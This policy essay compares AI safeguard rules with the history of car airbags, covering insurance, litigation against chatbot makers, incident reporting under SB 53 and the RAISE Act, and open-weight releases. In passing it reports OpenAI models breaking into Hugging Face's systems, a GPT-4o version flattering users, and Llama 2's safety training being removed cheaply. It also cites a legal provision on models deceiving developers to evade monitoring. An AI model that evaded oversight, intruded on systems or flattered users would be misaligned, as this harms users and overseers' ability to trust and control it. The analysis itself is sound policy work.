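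Insurers fear that one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $100,000 loss. The expected cost is $10 million a year whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, like most car crashes, the total will rarely differ from that by more than $2 million or $3 million. But if all the businesses use the same AI model and losses occur only when a flaw affects them all at once, the insurer will on average pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

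Some insurers do price smaller AI risks. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by chatbots that perform badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has written a safety standard for AI agents and combines insurance with audits against that standard. A business that had to pass such an audit could not easily drop the safeguards the audit covered. These policies mainly protect companies that use AI, so they reward the reliability those customers already want.

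An insurers' institute for AI, modeled on IIHS, would need claims data, and insurers that exclude AI will not collect much. But without coverage, developers bear more of their own losses, which should make them more careful if courts hold them responsible.

### What the lawsuits could change

For most of the airbag dispute, the courts reviewed government decisions. People injured in cars without airbags also sued manufacturers, but in 2000 the Supreme Court blocked many of those claims. In *Geier v. American Honda*, a driver hurt in a 1987 Accord argued that the car was defective because it had no airbag. The Court ruled against her five to four. It held that the government had deliberately written Standard 208 to let carmakers choose among passive restraints and phase them in, and that a lawsuit requiring airbags would conflict with that plan.

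A weak federal AI standard could protect developers in the same way. SB 53 avoids this by stating that its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that follows its own published framework can still be liable for negligence. Only the state attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, although safety staff can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting serious dangers or violations. The RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

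Families have brought ordinary injury claims against chatbot makers. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let her main claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The Raine family's suit against OpenAI is more directly about dropped safeguards.

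States have also sued. Utah brought a case in June 2025 that included claims about Snapchat's chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. A state can usually ask a court to order a change in the product. Under consumer protection law, it may only have to show that a company misled people about safety, which is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

If such suits succeed, they will raise the cost of dropping a safeguard that protects users. Under American rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, so developers need not hesitate to restore a safeguard. No such rule protects a company that removed one before the accident, and its internal messages about the decision could become the main evidence.

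Lawsuits are much less useful against catastrophic risks. A court awards compensation after the harm, and no developer could pay the damages from an attack that killed thousands of people.

### Counting harm

American police record crashes, and since 1975 NHTSA has kept a national file of every fatal one on a public road. Registrations show how many cars of each kind were in use. Researchers outside the government could therefore compare models with and without airbags, as IIHS did. Researchers needed NHTSA's file to discover that passenger airbags were killing more children than they saved.

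AI has nothing similar. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, relies largely on news stories, so a rise in its entries could mean more harm, more users or more press coverage. The database also doesn't record how many people used each model with each safeguard, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm.

The new state laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, but their narrow definitions will limit how much they help. In California, a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report it only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody appears to have been physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI may not have had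 to report the break-in to the state.

The reports that do arrive are confidential. California will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. New York will do the same from 2028, and it also exempts the original reports from its public records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Outside researchers will not be able to tell from these summaries whether harm rose after a particular company dropped a safeguard.

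Developers know much more than they publish. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. General Motors never had evidence on that scale and had to argue about 89 airbag inflations. OpenAI could measure within days how a change to a safeguard affected the model's answers to these users, although it would not usually learn what they did next.

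Even perfect reporting would reveal little about the risk of disasters. If serious incidents happen at random, three times a year on average, there is a one-in-twenty chance of a year with none. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence about safety. Developers have to rely on controlled tests instead, so cutting those tests does more damage than it would in an industry that could measure safety by counting deaths.

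### Recalls, quick updates and published models

Removing a dangerous airbag from cars already on the road was as hard as adding a missing one. Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold airbags whose inflators could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. These airbags have killed at least 28 people in the United States, and carmakers had to recall about 67 million of them. Although carmakers had a legal duty to repair the cars and there was a register of owners, some cars were still on the road unrepaired a decade after the main recalls began.

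A developer that runs its own model can correct a mistake far faster than a carmaker can. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. A developer can also try a change on a small share of users first, which carmakers could not do with a finished design. This is a good reason to allow experiments with safeguards against common and visible problems, such as unnecessary refusals. If a looser filter produces worse answers, the developer can find out within a week and switch back.

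Being able to restore a safety feature quickly is less reassuring when misuse is rare and severe. Suppose people send a model a million requests about dangerous biology each day, and one in 100,000 comes from someone who means harm. If the developer turns off its filter for a day, about ten of those harmful requests will get through, and nobody can take back the answers. A small trial would probably miss the problem, because a test on 1 percent of users would include such a request only about once every ten days.

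Speed also makes removal harder to notice. A buyer in 1977 could see that airbags were gone from the options list, but a hosted model looks the same after its developer changes a filter overnight. Under SB 53, the public might learn of a material change to the framework 30 days later. In the example above, about 300 dangerous requests would have got through by then.

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, because no register records who has copied the files and the developer cannot force an update on the copies. The European Commission could order a company to stop distributing such a model, but the order would not remove copies already on private computers. The safeguards are also easy to remove. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

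A developer that publishes its weights is therefore in a weaker position than General Motors, which could decide each year whether to offer the airbag again. The developer has to do its most careful testing before the first download. If the tests show that the model is dangerous without its safeguards, adding more will not help much, and the developer has to decide whether to publish at all. Publishing adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable model, but that cannot justify the first release of a dangerous new ability.
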